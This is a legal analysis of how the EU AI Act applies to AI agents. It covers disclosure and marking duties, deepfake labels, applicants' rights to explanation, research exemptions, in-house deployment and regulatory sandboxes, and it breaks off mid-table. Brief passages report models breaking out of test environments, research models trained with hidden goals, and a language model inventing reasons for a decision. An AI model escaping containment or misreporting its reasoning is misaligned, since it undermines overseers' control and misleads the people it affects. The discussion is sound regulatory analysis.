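The provider doesn't have to give notice if a "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" person would find it obvious that they are dealing with AI. The European Commission says that a provider relying on this exception must first work out whom the agent is likely to meet, including people outside its target audience, and then consider what an average member of that group would notice. That person should have "almost no doubt left", and it isn't enough that most people know agents exist.

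The Commission accepts the exception for a coding assistant available only to professional developers and for an office assistant used by trained staff who know that it is AI. It rejects the exception for systems open to the general public if it would be less obvious to vulnerable people, such as children or people with cognitive disabilities, that they are interacting with AI.

Many agents deal both with people who know they are AI and with people who don't. A programmer knows that her coding agent is AI, but if the agent writes to a volunteer who maintains free software, the volunteer may well mistake it for a person. The provider can omit the notice to the programmer but not the one to the volunteer.

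### Agents that deal only with machines

Article 50(1) requires notice to natural persons, so none is needed when an agent requests prices from an airline's computer. The European Commission excludes calls between AI systems, including agents, if their outputs are not intended to reach a person. If one agent in a group does the research and another talks to the customer, the customer must still be told that they are interacting with an AI system.

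The marking duty is similarly limited and doesn't cover web requests, browser actions, the agent's intermediate reasoning or messages that only machines process. Source code is also exempt, including comments that are an integral part of it. A program written by a coding agent therefore needs no mark, but a report the agent writes to explain the program to a client generally does.

### Marking and the code of practice

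Article 50(2) requires the provider to ensure that software can recognise the agent's output as AI-generated. The provider can, for example, attach metadata to a file or use a watermark. A text watermark typically makes a language model choose certain words slightly more often, and a detection program can recognise this pattern statistically if the text is long enough. The provider must also make a means of detection available to people who may see the content.

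The European Commission requires the marking to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. Correcting grammar and translating a text don't trigger the marking duty, but summarising one does. Strictly technical output is also exempt if only a defined group of professionals inside the provider's and deployer's organisations will see it.

A company that builds an agent on another developer's model can rely on that developer's marking, but it remains responsible for compliance. Developers' marking choices therefore matter for many agents. Uuk (2026) reported in August, in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, that Anthropic has set out how it will mark text from its Claude models.

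Providers can follow a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published on 10 June 2026. *Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), an alert from the law firm Morais Leitão, reports that the Commission found the code adequate on 8 July and that the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which represents the member states, endorsed this assessment the next day. The European Commission (2026) listed 266 signatories on 18 November, up from about 190 at the end of July. They include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI.

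For companies that sign the code, authorities will mainly check whether they follow it. The European Commission expects other companies to show compliance in other ways, such as by comparing their measures with the code's, and warns that they may receive more requests for information. The code covers marking and the labels that deployers must provide, but not the notice required by Article 50(1), so signatories still have to work out how to tell people that they are dealing with an AI agent.

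### Labels for deepfakes and public-interest texts

Deployers must label deepfakes in a way that people can see or hear without special tools. A deepfake is AI-generated or manipulated image, audio or video content that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. The European Commission interprets "existing" to include anything that could plausibly exist, so a realistic video of an invented doctor can be a deepfake. Content can be a deepfake even if the deployer doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

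The labelling duty covers text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, such as politics, health or consumer safety. The deployer can omit the label if a person with relevant knowledge has reviewed the substance, including the facts, and someone has editorial responsibility. A spelling check or a quick approval isn't enough. The exception no longer applies if an AI system makes substantive changes after the review, so an article that an agent updates on its own would lose the exception with the first substantive update.

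Private individuals owe no label, but the agent's provider must still mark the deepfakes they make with it.

### An e-mail to a stranger

Suppose Maria asks her personal agent to find her a flat, and it e-mails a landlord she has never met. The agent's provider must ensure the landlord is told that they are dealing with an AI. The European Commission gives the example of an AI label at the top of the e-mail. Under the guidelines, the agent should also disclose that it is writing for Maria. The provider must also mark the text as AI-generated, if this is technically feasible for such a short message.

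If the agent only drafts the e-mail and Maria reads it properly and sends it herself, the landlord is dealing with Maria and needs no notice. The provider still has to mark the text unless the agent merely polished what she had written. The rule is less clear if the agent shows her thirty e-mails and she approves them all with one click. Since the Commission requires proper review, the provider should keep the label here.

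Maria might also delete the label. Article 50(1) doesn't prohibit this, even if she uses the agent for her business, because it binds only the provider. But the provider must ensure that people are effectively informed throughout the agent's life, so offering a setting that turns the label off would be risky.

A provider outside the EU may have no duty if it doesn't offer the agent in the EU. The European Commission writes that incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised use of the output in the EU should not by itself bring such a provider under these rules. If an American user's agent happens to write to a landlord in Lisbon, its provider might fall under this exception, although the provider of an e-mail agent can easily foresee that it will write to people abroad.

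### A telephone call to a shop

Next, Maria's agent calls a bakery to order a cake. At the start of the call, the agent must say that it is an AI and, under the guidelines, who it is calling for. A special tone alone is not enough. The provider owes this notice to the shop assistant even though the bakery is a business. If the shop assistant hands the phone to the baker, the agent must identify itself again, because this is the baker's first interaction with it.

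The agent's voice is synthetic audio, which the provider normally has to mark. The European Commission exempts content that people consume immediately and nobody records, if marking isn't technically feasible and the listener knows the content is AI-generated. An agent that records its calls could not use this exemption.

The bakery might use its own agent to order flour in a copy of the owner's voice. If the mill's staff would mistake the voice for the owner's, it is a deepfake, and the bakery, as the deployer, must disclose that it is artificial. A clear statement at the start of the call that the caller is an AI system with an artificial voice could probably satisfy both the provider's duty and the bakery's.

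### A post on a website

Suppose a pharmacy chain lets an agent write and publish blog articles about vaccinations without review. The agent's provider must mark the text, and the chain must add a visible label because the articles inform the public about health. The chain could leave out the label if a pharmacist checked every article for accuracy and the chain took editorial responsibility.

People who only read an agent's article are not interacting with the agent. If it also answers their comments, it is interacting with them, and the provider must make sure its answers identify it as AI. The European Commission lists bots on social networks among the systems that Article 50(1) covers.

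Under the AI Act, a website that only hosts the posts is not a deployer and does not have to label them. The Commission encourages such websites to preserve the marks and labels, but they don't have to.

### A negotiation that a person reads later

Suppose a hotel's AI purchasing agent negotiates the price of towels overnight with a supplier's AI agent, and the hotel manager reads the messages the next morning and decides whether to buy. While only the agents are negotiating, neither has to tell the other that it is an AI. If an employee of the supplier joins the negotiation, the hotel's agent must tell that employee that it is an AI.

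Reading the old messages of the supplier's agent doesn't count as interacting with it, but the manager's own agent should identify itself as AI when it asks her to authorise the purchase. The European Commission specifically mentions agents that rely on the output of other AI systems. It doesn't expressly require her agent to tell her that the supplier's side was also AI, but she would need to know this to judge how firm the offer is.

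The providers must mark the messages or not depending on what the messages are for. The Commission exempts output that is meant "exclusively" for machines, as long as people do not perceive it. If the hotel's agent is designed to show the messages to a manager, its provider can't rely on the exemption, and should also mark any summary the agent writes for her. The supplier's agent is harder to classify, because its provider may not know that anybody will read the messages. Read literally, the guidelines would require marking as soon as an auditor opened the log, long after the agent had sent the messages. It makes more sense to ask whether the provider could reasonably expect a person to read them.

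### What employers must tell workers and applicants

Deployers of high-risk agents will have additional duties from December 2027. Under Article 26(7), an employer must inform its workers and their representatives before it uses a high-risk system on them at work. A hospital that wants an agent to allocate shifts according to nurses' past behaviour would have to tell the nurses and their representatives, such as a works council.

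Article 26(11) covers other people too. If an agent with a use listed in Annex III makes or helps make decisions about people, the deployer must tell those people that they are subject to its use. A hospital that recruits with the hiring agent has to inform every applicant. According to the Act's preamble, the hospital should also tell them the agent's purpose, the type of decision involved and that they have a right to an explanation.

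This information differs from the notice under Article 50(1), because an applicant may know that an AI system is writing to her without knowing that it is also scoring her. If an agent scores applications without ever contacting applicants, Article 50(1) requires no notice, but the hospital must still tell them about the scoring. The European Commission allows both pieces of information in a single message. The agent's first e-mail could state that the sender is an AI system acting for the hospital and that the hospital also uses it to score applications.

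### The rejected applicant's right to an explanation

Suppose the hiring agent gives a nurse 54 points out of 100, and the hospital rejects her. Article 86 gives her a right to an explanation from the hospital if three conditions are met:

- the hospital based its decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, other than one for critical infrastructure
- the decision has legal effects or affects her in a similarly significant way
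- she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.

Losing a job opportunity would probably be significant enough, and a nurse who suspects discrimination could point to her fundamental rights.

The hospital must give a clear and meaningful explanation of the agent's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. "Our system found other candidates more suitable" would not be enough. The hospital might instead explain that the agent set a threshold of 70 points and counted only four of the nurse's seven years of experience because it could not verify the rest, and that a personnel officer approved the rejection without changing the score. The nurse could then send proof of the missing years. Article 86 doesn't oblige the hospital to reconsider, but she could use the explanation in a complaint or a court case.

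The hospital should base its answer on the agent's logs. If the hospital instead asked the agent why it had rejected her, the language model might produce a plausible reason that had played no part in the score. The instructions for use that the company must supply should also help the hospital interpret the result.

Article 86 refers to a decision "taken by the deployer", which is slightly awkward wording for agents that act alone. A hospital might argue that the agent, not the hospital, rejected a nurse's job application. This argument should fail, since the hospital chose to let the agent send rejections on its behalf. Otherwise, applicants would lose the right to an explanation whenever an employer removed the last human check.

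Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. Data protection law entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of certain solely automated decisions. A nurse whom an agent rejects today, with no person involved, may be able to use that right. Article 86 will matter most when a personnel officer has approved the agent's proposal, because the decision may then no longer be solely automated.

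Some applicants may have to wait until after December 2027. The exemption for older systems in Article 111(2) covers deployers as well as providers, so a hospital with an exempt hiring agent would seem not to owe applicants the information under Article 26(11) or the explanation under Article 86. A nurse applying there could then learn from the agent's e-mail that she was dealing with AI, but have no right under the AI Act to find out how it had affected her application.

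## What do the research and testing exemptions cover, and is in-house use among them?

The AI Act has two exemptions for research. Article 2(6) covers AI systems and models that exist only for scientific research, including while researchers use them. Article 2(8) covers research, testing and development work on any system or model before its release. A company that tests an unreleased agent in a closed test environment is therefore normally outside the Act. It is less clear whether the company stays outside the Act once its own staff start using the agent. That depends on what they use it for and which country they work in.

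### The wording of the two exemptions

Article 2(6) exempts AI systems and models, "including their output", if scientific research and development is the "sole purpose" for which somebody developed them and put them into service. The reference to output matters because the Act can otherwise apply to a foreign system whose output is used in the EU. If a laboratory in Boston builds an agent purely to study proteins and sends the results to colleagues in Leuven, the results don't bring the agent under the Act. A system must be both developed and put into service solely for research, so a hospital that builds a system for research and also lets doctors consult it for diagnoses cannot rely on the exemption.

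Under Article 2(8), the Act does not apply to "any research, testing or development activity" on systems or models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service". The exemption covers commercial work, so the software company behind the hiring agent can rely on it even though it plans to sell the agent. The word "or" suggests that the exemption ends when the agent is placed on the market or put into service, whichever happens first.

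The exemption in Article 2(8) has two limits. Developers must still follow other EU law, so a company that tests the hiring agent on real people's CVs has to comply with data protection law. The exemption also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, for which the Act has separate rules.

| | Article 2(6) | Article 2(8) |
|---|---|---|
| What is exempt | A system or model, with its output | Research, testing and development work |
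| Permitted purpose | Scientific research only | Any, including a commercial product |
| When it ends | When somebody puts the system or model to another use | When the provider releases the system or model |
| Tests in real-world conditions | No express rule | Not exempt |

Both provisions mention putting models into service, which looks like loose drafting, since the Act defines that form of release only for AI systems.

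A project can move from one exemption to the other. *Challenges in applying the EU AI act research exemptions to contemporary AI research* (Meszaros, Huys and Ioannidis, 2026) describes a university that builds a system to analyse cancer images and uses it only in the laboratory. Article 2(8) covers the work until the system is ready, and Article 2(6) covers the system from then on.

### Scientific and product-oriented research

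According to Recital 25 of the AI Act, reproduced in the AI Act Explorer (an online edition of the Act), scientific and product-oriented research are both exempt before release. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives*, a short summary for the public, likewise describes research, development and prototyping before release as outside the Act, without distinguishing between purposes. A company that tests a commercial agent before release therefore doesn't have to show that its tests are scientific research.

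The distinction starts to matter when somebody puts the system to use, because from then on only a system built and used purely for science remains exempt. Under Recital 25, any other AI system used for research "should remain subject to the provisions of this Regulation". So a biologist who asks a commercial agent to plan her experiments is using a regulated system, even if her work is purely scientific. Meszaros and colleagues reach the same conclusion about a university that buys a company's cancer diagnosis system and uses it only for studies.

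The Act doesn't define scientific research. Working for a company does not by itself make a researcher's work product-oriented. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (Wernick and Meding, 2025) reports that some legal commentators would count work at a corporate unit such as Google Health as scientific in certain circumstances. Under Recital 25, researchers should also follow recognised ethical and professional standards. Recitals are not binding, but courts use them to interpret the articles.

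### Can an exemption begin again?

Suppose the software company has been selling the hiring agent for a year and now builds a second version with a new language model. Article 2(8) has no rule for new versions. On a strict reading, the agent is already on the market, so work on the second version doesn't count as pre-release work. On a more generous reading, the second version is a separate system, and the company can test it freely until it replaces the first.

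The generous view fits the rest of the Act better when the change is large. A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, which makes sense only if the modified agent is in effect a new product. The strict view is more natural for a small update, because customers will go on using the same agent. The choice between the two views has limited practical consequences, because the company must monitor the version on sale and control changes through its quality management system either way.

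Under either view, the company could not try out the second version on its customers' real work. If it sends half of a hospital's job applications to that version without telling anyone, the agent is already scoring real nurses. The company has either released the second version or begun a test in real-world conditions, and Article 2(8) exempts neither.

Article 2(6) raises a different problem when developers change a system's purpose. Meszaros and colleagues discuss developers who start building a system to detect skin cancer in patients, decide halfway through to use it only for research, and never use it to treat anyone. A literal reading of the provision might exclude this system, because research was not its sole purpose throughout development. They call that result illogical, and it is hard to see whom it would protect. A court could avoid it by looking at the purpose for which the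 developers completed the system.

If a research model turns out to have commercial value, the Act's wording doesn't require it to lose its exemption for the past, since a provider's duties depend on releasing a product and the researchers had not released one. But a company that wants to sell a high-risk system based on the model will need records of the model's data and design choices, and a research team that never expected to sell anything may not have kept them.

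### Are the boundaries workable?

Meszaros and colleagues doubt that the legislators' view of research matches how researchers work. Universities work with companies, and some public funders require an industrial partner even for projects with no obvious application. A researcher may not know whether the work will lead to a product. EU law has no common definition of scientific research, and the research exceptions in data protection and copyright law are also loosely worded. A company could exploit this by describing a commercial project as science. Interoperable Europe, an EU portal on digital public services, reported in January 2026 that stakeholders had asked for more detail on how the research exemptions work in practice.

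This criticism matters little to a company that is still testing a commercial agent, because Article 2(8) exempts commercial and scientific work alike. The company does have to watch the exemption's other limit, which is that it does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Act defines such testing but does not define real-world conditions. Meszaros and colleagues imagine a developer who claims to work in a pure simulation while regularly feeding live data into it.

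They expect such tricks to fail because they think the Act applies to any system that affects people in the EU. But under Article 2(1), whether the Act applies depends on where a provider releases a system, where a deployer is based or where somebody uses the output. A test can affect people in the EU without meeting any of these conditions.

### Researchers who publish their models

Machine-learning researchers routinely upload their code and models to platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face when they publish a paper, and the major conferences encourage this. Wernick and Meding argue that this can count as placing a model on the market, since the Act also covers supply free of charge. A demonstration on a website can also be an AI system. They add that the research exemption in Article 2(6) doesn't cover these releases, because it applies to putting a system into service but not to placing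 it on the market. Meszaros and colleagues apply the exemption to both, but Wernick and Meding's reading is closer to the text.

An uploaded model is on the market only if the researcher supplied it "in the course of a commercial activity". Under the Commission's Blue Guide, a handbook on EU product rules, whether supply is commercial depends on how regularly somebody supplies goods and with what intentions, and occasional supplies by charities and hobbyists do not count. Wernick and Meding respond to the objection that a researcher's upload is not commercial by arguing that commercial activity includes anything done in a professional context. They point out that public authorities can also be providers.

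This reply relies on a rather broad reading of "commercial". A doctoral student who uploads one model with a thesis is acting professionally but hardly supplying a market. A company laboratory that publishes a new model every few months under the company's name has a much weaker case that its releases are not commercial.

The likely burden is also smaller than the title *Beware!* suggests. A published model is not a high-risk system, because Article 6 classifies only systems. Wernick and Meding themselves note that, according to the recitals, the duties for general-purpose models do not extend to people who develop a model for scientific purposes. Researchers face the clearest risk when they publish a finished tool for a use listed in Annex III, such as a working program that ranks job applicants. The open-source exemption would not cover that tool either.

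Wernick and Meding advise researchers to publish models rather than complete systems, to state that the model is for scientific research only, and to make users agree to this. They acknowledge that the legal effect of such terms is unknown. They also warn that even in-house research on a prohibited system could be unlawful, since Article 5 bans the use of such systems as well as their sale. That is doubtful, because where the exemptions in Articles 2(6) and 2(8) cover the research, none of the Act applies, including Article 5.

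### When a developer uses its own agent

AI companies often use their models long before the public can. Pistillo (2026) notes in *Internal deployment in the AI Act* that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its release, and that Anthropic's staff made substantial use of Claude Opus 4.7 before customers had it. METR, which measures what AI models can do, estimated in early 2026 that the leading companies' internal models were on average about two months ahead of their public ones.

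Some of these models help build their successors. Pistillo describes this as potentially concerning because people might lose the ability to understand or control the result. California's Senate Bill 53 expressly requires large developers to manage catastrophic risks from internal use of their most capable models, but the AI Act has no express rule on the subject.

The fullest analysis of how the Act might apply to internal use comes from Apollo Research, an organisation that studies dangerous behaviour in AI models. Its *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) summarises a long legal memorandum, which Pistillo later developed into a chapter for a commentary on the Act. Apollo Research calls the question open but firmly concludes that internal use brings a system or model under the Act unless the company built it and uses it purely for scientific research.

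The argument starts from four phrases in Article 2(1):

| Who falls under the Act | How internal use could fit |
|---|---|
| Providers that put a system into service in the EU | The developer supplies the system for its own use there |
| Providers that place a system on the EU market | The developer makes the system available for use in its own business |
| Deployers established or located in the EU | An EU developer, or the EU staff of a foreign one, uses the system |
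| Providers and deployers elsewhere, if the system's output is used in the EU | The developer runs the system abroad and sends the results to its staff in the EU |

Putting into service is the most convincing of these, because Article 3 expressly includes supply "for own use". The use must match the system's intended purpose, but an internal tool may have few documents that state one. Pistillo argues that if the developer meant the system to be used internally, that is its intended purpose. Otherwise, a company could escape the Act by not documenting a purpose.

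The condition about purpose also helps to separate use from testing, which companies tend to mix. Anthropic, for example, has described giving staff early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 for "provisional internal use and evaluation". A practical way to tell use from testing is to ask whether somebody would have to do the task even if the company had nothing to learn about the model. An engineer who asks an agent to fix a bug that customers have reported, and then ships the fix, is using the agent. If she gives it a bug that a colleague fixed last year and compares the two solutions, she is testing it. When staff do both at once, the company can hardly claim that it is only testing.

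The argument that in-house use counts as placing a system on the market is weaker. Pistillo relies on the Blue Guide, which describes commercial activity as supply in a business-related context, and on the EU's deforestation regulation, which defines it to include use in a company's own business. The Commission also includes "used for internal processes" in an example of placing a general-purpose model on the market. But Pistillo concedes that this reading strains the natural meaning of "placing on the market" and leaves little difference between that and "putting into service". If every business use of one's own system placed it on the market, the legislators would seldom have needed to mention own use in the definition of "putting into service".

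When employees use an internal coding agent, the deployer is the company or its EU subsidiary, because a deployer uses a system under its own authority and employees work under their employer's. Pistillo suggests instead that a foreign developer's technical staff in the EU could themselves qualify as deployers if they use such an agent from overseas. The distinction makes little difference for a company with an office in Dublin, but the result is less certain for a company whose only presence in the EU is one engineer working from home in Lisbon.

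The rule on output fits Pistillo's example, in which a developer runs a research agent abroad and its staff in the EU work with the findings. But the rule's limits are unclear. If an agent in California writes part of an app that Europeans use, its output is in some sense used in the EU. On that view, most of the world's large software companies would fall under the Act because of the tools their programmers use. It would be more sensible to cover only output that somebody in the EU uses directly, such as a score, a report or a recommendation.

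### Own use "in the Union"

In-house use counts as putting into service only if the system is supplied for own use "in the Union", and Pistillo notes that it remains unclear how authorities will interpret this phrase. Their interpretation matters a great deal because most of the leading AI companies are American.

Suppose a developer in San Francisco has an unreleased agent, and all the staff who use it and all the servers are in the United States. The agent isn't in service in the EU, because the developer isn't using it there. The developer also isn't placing it on the EU market or deploying it in the EU. The Act could then cover the agent only through its rule on output used in the EU.

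Suppose engineers in the company's Dublin office use the agent over the internet while it runs on servers in Oregon. Pistillo cites access for staff in EU offices as an example of own use in the EU, which seems right. A company that offers a cloud service to Irish customers from American servers is on the EU market, so it would be odd if use by its own staff in Ireland didn't count as use in the EU because the servers are in America.

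In the reverse case, engineers in San Francisco use an agent that runs in a data centre in Finland. The computing happens in the EU, but nobody there gives the agent instructions or receives its results. If the users' location is decisive, this is not use in the EU. That conclusion becomes less certain the longer an agent works alone. When an agent runs for a week without human input, nobody is operating it during that time, in San Francisco or anywhere else. Authorities could still look at where the people who set the task and use the results are located, but they could also argue that a system acting from Finland is in use there.

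If the location of staff determines whether this part of the Act applies, a company can avoid it by denying its European offices access to its newest models. Engineers in San Francisco would keep using the same agent for the same work, so the restriction would not make anyone safer.

If the company lets its Dublin office use the agent, later tests of the same version could lose the exemption, even in San Francisco. Use in Dublin would put the agent into service, and Article 2(8) exempts only work done before a system is "placed on the market or put into service", wherever that work takes place. The company could reply that it is still developing the product for its public release, but the word "or" suggests that either event is enough to end the exemption.

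### The arguments for leaving internal use out

Article 2(8) covers the work that leads up to a company's internal use of an agent, but not the use itself. The exemption ends when the company puts the agent into service, and using it in-house can count as doing so. Pistillo discusses the provision as the basis for one of three objections, since a company that has not yet sold its agent may think it is still in development. Pistillo finds it unclear which kinds of work the exemption includes. Apollo Research counts planning and experiments, a model's initial training on large amounts of data, and the later training that refines it.

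Another objection relies on Article 2(6), because much internal use is research of some kind. To define "scientific", Pistillo turns to REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which defines scientific research separately from research aimed at products and processes. Under REACH, scientific research takes place in controlled conditions and normally involves less than one tonne of a substance a year. Pistillo draws two criteria from these definitions, scale and purpose.

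Scale is a poor guide to whether work on software counts as scientific research, because software has no standard unit of quantity like the tonne. As Pistillo acknowledges, pure science can also be done on a very large scale. The group that announced the discovery of the Higgs boson at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, listed about 3,000 authors. EU data protection law does not use scale to define scientific research either.

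The purpose of the research is a better test. Pistillo's example of scientific research is work on "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately train to have a fault, such as a hidden goal, so they can study it. Finding a way to use computer chips more efficiently, by contrast, would be product-oriented. The line is still blurred, because a general discovery about how models learn may end up in next year's product. But an agent that a company uses to improve its next commercial model is clearly not used for science alone. The Article 2(6) exemption would therefore not cover most of the internal research that worries Apollo Research.

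### Models inside internal systems

The last and most serious objection concerns general-purpose models. Article 2(1) covers their providers only when they place a model on the market, and the definition in Article 3(63) excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. A company could therefore argue that the duties for general-purpose models do not apply to a model it has never released outside the company.

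Pistillo replies that staff rarely use a model on its own. To do useful work, it needs an interface, tools and permissions, which make it part of an AI system. Under Recital 97, when a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market". An internal agent in service in the EU would therefore bring its model under the Act as well.

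The factual step in this argument is sound, particularly for agents, which cannot do anything without tools. The legal steps are weaker. The agent must be in service in the EU, so the uncertainty about own use applies here too. The link from the system to the model appears only in a recital, and it goes beyond Article 3, which requires supply on the EU market. A company could object that a recital cannot create a new form of release.

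Recital 97 also contains an exception. The duties for models should "in any case" not apply when a provider uses its own model for a purely internal process that is not essential for providing a product or service to others and doesn't affect the rights of natural persons. Pistillo quotes this sentence in a footnote but does not account for it in the conclusion. The conclusion is therefore too broad for models, because some uses unrelated to science are also exempt, such as having an agent file the company's own invoices.

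Other internal uses are harder to place:

- An agent that assesses employees affects their rights, so the exception does not apply.
- An agent that writes the code of a product is probably essential for providing it, at least if the company could no longer keep up without the agent.
- An agent that does research for the next model could fall on either side. Customers can use the present product without that research, but there may be no next product without it.

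The exception is least clear for in-house use, the use that concerns Apollo Research most. This uncertainty matters more for models than for systems. An internal agent for programming or research is not high-risk, so the Act would impose few requirements on it as a system. But the provider of a model with systemic risk has to assess and reduce large-scale risks.

### Four examples

| Example | Likely position | How certain? |
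|---|---|---|
| A benchmark run on an unreleased model | Exempt under Article 2(8) | Fairly certain |
| A model built and used only for interpretability research | Exempt under Article 2(8), then under Article 2(6) | Fairly certain while its use stays purely scientific |
| An unreleased agent that writes the company's production code, with all users outside the EU | Outside the Act | Likely, unless the code counts as output used in the EU |
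| The same agent, also used by staff in Dublin | The agent is covered, and probably its model too | Likely for the agent, less so for the model |

In the benchmark run, a developer gives an unreleased model 500 programming problems in an isolated test environment and uses the solutions only to count how many are correct. This is testing before release, even though the developer hopes to sell the model. If the same version were already on sale in the EU, Article 2(8) would not cover the run. A run in which the model breaks out of its test environment is a harder case, and the 2026 incidents of this kind have become the first enforcement test of the EU's AI rules, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

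Interpretability research studies how a model arrives at its answers. Pistillo mentions an experiment in which OpenAI trained models similar to the outdated GPT-2 and forced most of their internal connections to zero, which made the computations easier to follow. Such a model has no use as a product. It should keep its research exemption even if OpenAI later applies what it learned to a commercial model, because the exemption in Article 2(6) depends on the purpose of the research model itself. It would lose the exemption if OpenAI started using it to monitor customers' conversations.

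The production agent is no longer under test, because engineers in San Francisco rely on it for code that the company ships to customers and that they would need even if they weren't testing the agent. If the agent ran in the EU under the same conditions, it would be in service there. But all its users are in the United States, so it isn't, and the Act probably doesn't apply. European customers do use the company's product, but treating the code in that product as the agent's output would stretch Article 2(1)(c) a long way.

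Once engineers in Dublin start using the agent, the company is using its own system in the EU for its intended purpose. That makes the company the agent's provider under the Act, and its Irish subsidiary is probably a deployer. Their duties for the agent itself are light. They must support AI literacy among their staff, but they don't need to tell professional programmers that their coding tool is AI. The model is a larger issue because Recital 97 suggests that it counts as placed on the market. The exception for internal processes is unlikely to apply, since the company's products depend on the code the agent writes.

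The legal position would be much clearer if the Dublin office also used the agent to rate its programmers' work, because Annex III lists monitoring and evaluating workers' performance as a high-risk use. From December 2027, the company would then need a conformity assessment for the agent, even though it has never offered the agent to a customer.

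## What may be tested in a regulatory sandbox or in real-world conditions?

The AI Act offers two ways to test an unreleased high-risk agent on real people. A company can join a regulatory sandbox, which a public authority supervises, or it can run the test on its own under the conditions in Articles 60 and 61. A test that meets the conditions does not count as a release, so the company can run it before completing a conformity assessment.

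### Two meanings of "sandbox"

An AI regulatory sandbox is a legal programme, which Article 3(55) defines as a framework "set up by a competent authority" in which a provider develops and tests an innovative AI system for a limited time under an agreed plan. Software engineers use "sandbox" to mean an isolated computing environment, where a developer might run an agent with a fake mailbox and no internet connection so that its mistakes harm nobody.

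A regulatory sandbox may consist mostly of meetings and written advice, without any technical isolation. A developer can also build a fully isolated test environment without any authority knowing about it.

Only the regulatory sandbox has legal effects under the Act. Tests in a developer's own environment are usually outside the Act because Article 2(8) exempts testing before release, whatever the developer calls that environment. If the developer connects the agent to a hospital's real mailbox, calling the test a "sandbox" doesn't extend the exemption. *Testbed Europe* (2026), a legal commentary from the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, makes the same point about products that companies label "beta". Such labels don't change whether a product counts as released, because the Act's definitions of release cover free products and a provider's own use.

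### From application to exit report

Joining a regulatory sandbox is voluntary. Article 57 doesn't restrict sandboxes to high-risk systems, as the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes, so a coding agent or a personal assistant could take part too. A general-purpose model apparently could not join on its own, since Article 57 mentions only AI systems.

The details depend on rules that the Commission has yet to adopt. A draft, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation* (2025), shows how the process might work. A provider applies to the authority, alone or with a deployer, so the software company behind the hiring agent could apply together with a hospital. The agent must be unreleased or, if it is already on sale, about to undergo a substantial modification. The authority considers:

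- whether the provider needs help with specific legal or practical problems
- how much regulators could learn from the project
- how far the project serves the public interest
- how mature, economically viable and innovative the system is.

The authority must answer an application within three months, and a rejected applicant can appeal. Small and medium-sized companies have priority and normally pay nothing. Larger companies may have to pay a fee. A company without an office in the EU must pay a fee and appoint a representative who accepts responsibility for its participation.

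The company and the authority then agree on a sandbox plan. Under the draft, the plan sets out the objectives, activities, end date, legal requirements under examination and safeguards. It also includes a procedure for serious incidents if the risks warrant one. The draft doesn't mention agents, but to set useful limits, a plan for the hiring agent would almost certainly need to list its tools, the accounts it can use and the people it may contact.

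During the project, the authority advises the company on how to comply and helps it identify risks. If a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights appears, the company must reduce it. Under Article 57(11), the authority can suspend the tests or end the company's participation if, for example, the hiring agent gives older nurses lower scores and the company can't find out why. The draft also allows this if the company breaks the plan.

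At the end of a sandbox, the company can ask for written proof of the activities it has completed, and the authority writes an exit report on the results and lessons. Market surveillance authorities and notified bodies must take both documents "positively" into account to speed up conformity assessments, but neither document replaces the assessment. According to the European Commission, leaving a sandbox does not create a presumption of conformity or give the company permission to sell the system.

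The documents would therefore help the provider of a biometric agent more than the provider of the hiring agent. A notified body assessing the biometric agent might skip some tests that the authority has already supervised. The hiring agent's provider does its own assessment, so the report would mainly serve as evidence if an authority later questioned the result.

### Fines and liability

Under Article 57(12), authorities may not impose administrative fines on a sandbox participant for breaching the AI Act if it keeps to the sandbox plan and the terms of participation and follows the authority's guidance in good faith. A company that ignores a warning about its agent loses this protection. If another authority, such as a data protection authority, was actively involved in supervising the system and gave guidance, the protection also covers the law that authority enforces.

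Participants remain liable for damage to others. Suppose the agent writes to a nurse's current employer during a sandbox project, and she loses her job. She can sue the participating company under ordinary liability law, even if it followed the plan. Under fault-based rules, the case could depend on whether the company took enough care, and it is unclear whether following the plan would show that it did. Critics, including the researchers Buocz, Pfotenhauer and Eisenberger, argue that liability may deter developers from joining and suggest insurance as one remedy.

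Article 59 also lets some sandbox participants reuse personal data lawfully collected for a different purpose, if they are developing a system that safeguards a substantial public interest in an area such as public health, energy or transport. The data must be needed to meet the high-risk requirements, and anonymous or synthetic data must not be enough. A commercial hiring agent would probably not qualify, even if some of its customers are public hospitals.

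### Sandboxes and rules that are still missing

Each member state must have at least one regulatory sandbox in operation by 2 August 2027, a deadline the European Parliament and Council moved from 2 August 2026. States can meet this requirement with a joint sandbox. The quality of the sandboxes may vary. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) warns that some authorities may have more resources than others and that providers might choose the less strict sandboxes.

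The 2026 amendment also allows the AI Office to set up an EU-level sandbox for the systems it supervises, such as an agent whose developer also made the underlying model. The Commission wrote in the explanatory memorandum to its original proposal that the AI Office would do this from 2028, but the final law sets no date and makes the sandbox optional. Member states remain free to run sandboxes for systems under their own supervision, so a large developer's own agent might have no sandbox to join if the AI Office doesn't act. Smaller companies would have priority in the EU-level sandbox, although many of the agents it covers come from very large ones.

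The Commission published its draft of the common rules for regulatory sandboxes on 2 December 2025, according to Europalov, a Norwegian website that tracks EU law. It invited comments until 13 January 2026 (European Commission, *Regulatory Sandboxes*). The European Data Protection Supervisor sent formal comments on 6 March (EDPS, 2026). In April, the European Parliamentary Research Service reported that the Commission had not yet adopted any rules, and it appears that the Commission still had not done so by early December 2026. The draft needs changes because it still gives the old deadline for national sandboxes and because legislators asked in July for more detailed rules on how the authorities should work together.

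### The conditions for testing outside a sandbox

A company that doesn't want to join a regulatory sandbox can test a high-risk system in real-world conditions under Article 60. It must meet all of these conditions:

| Condition | What the company must do |
|---|---|
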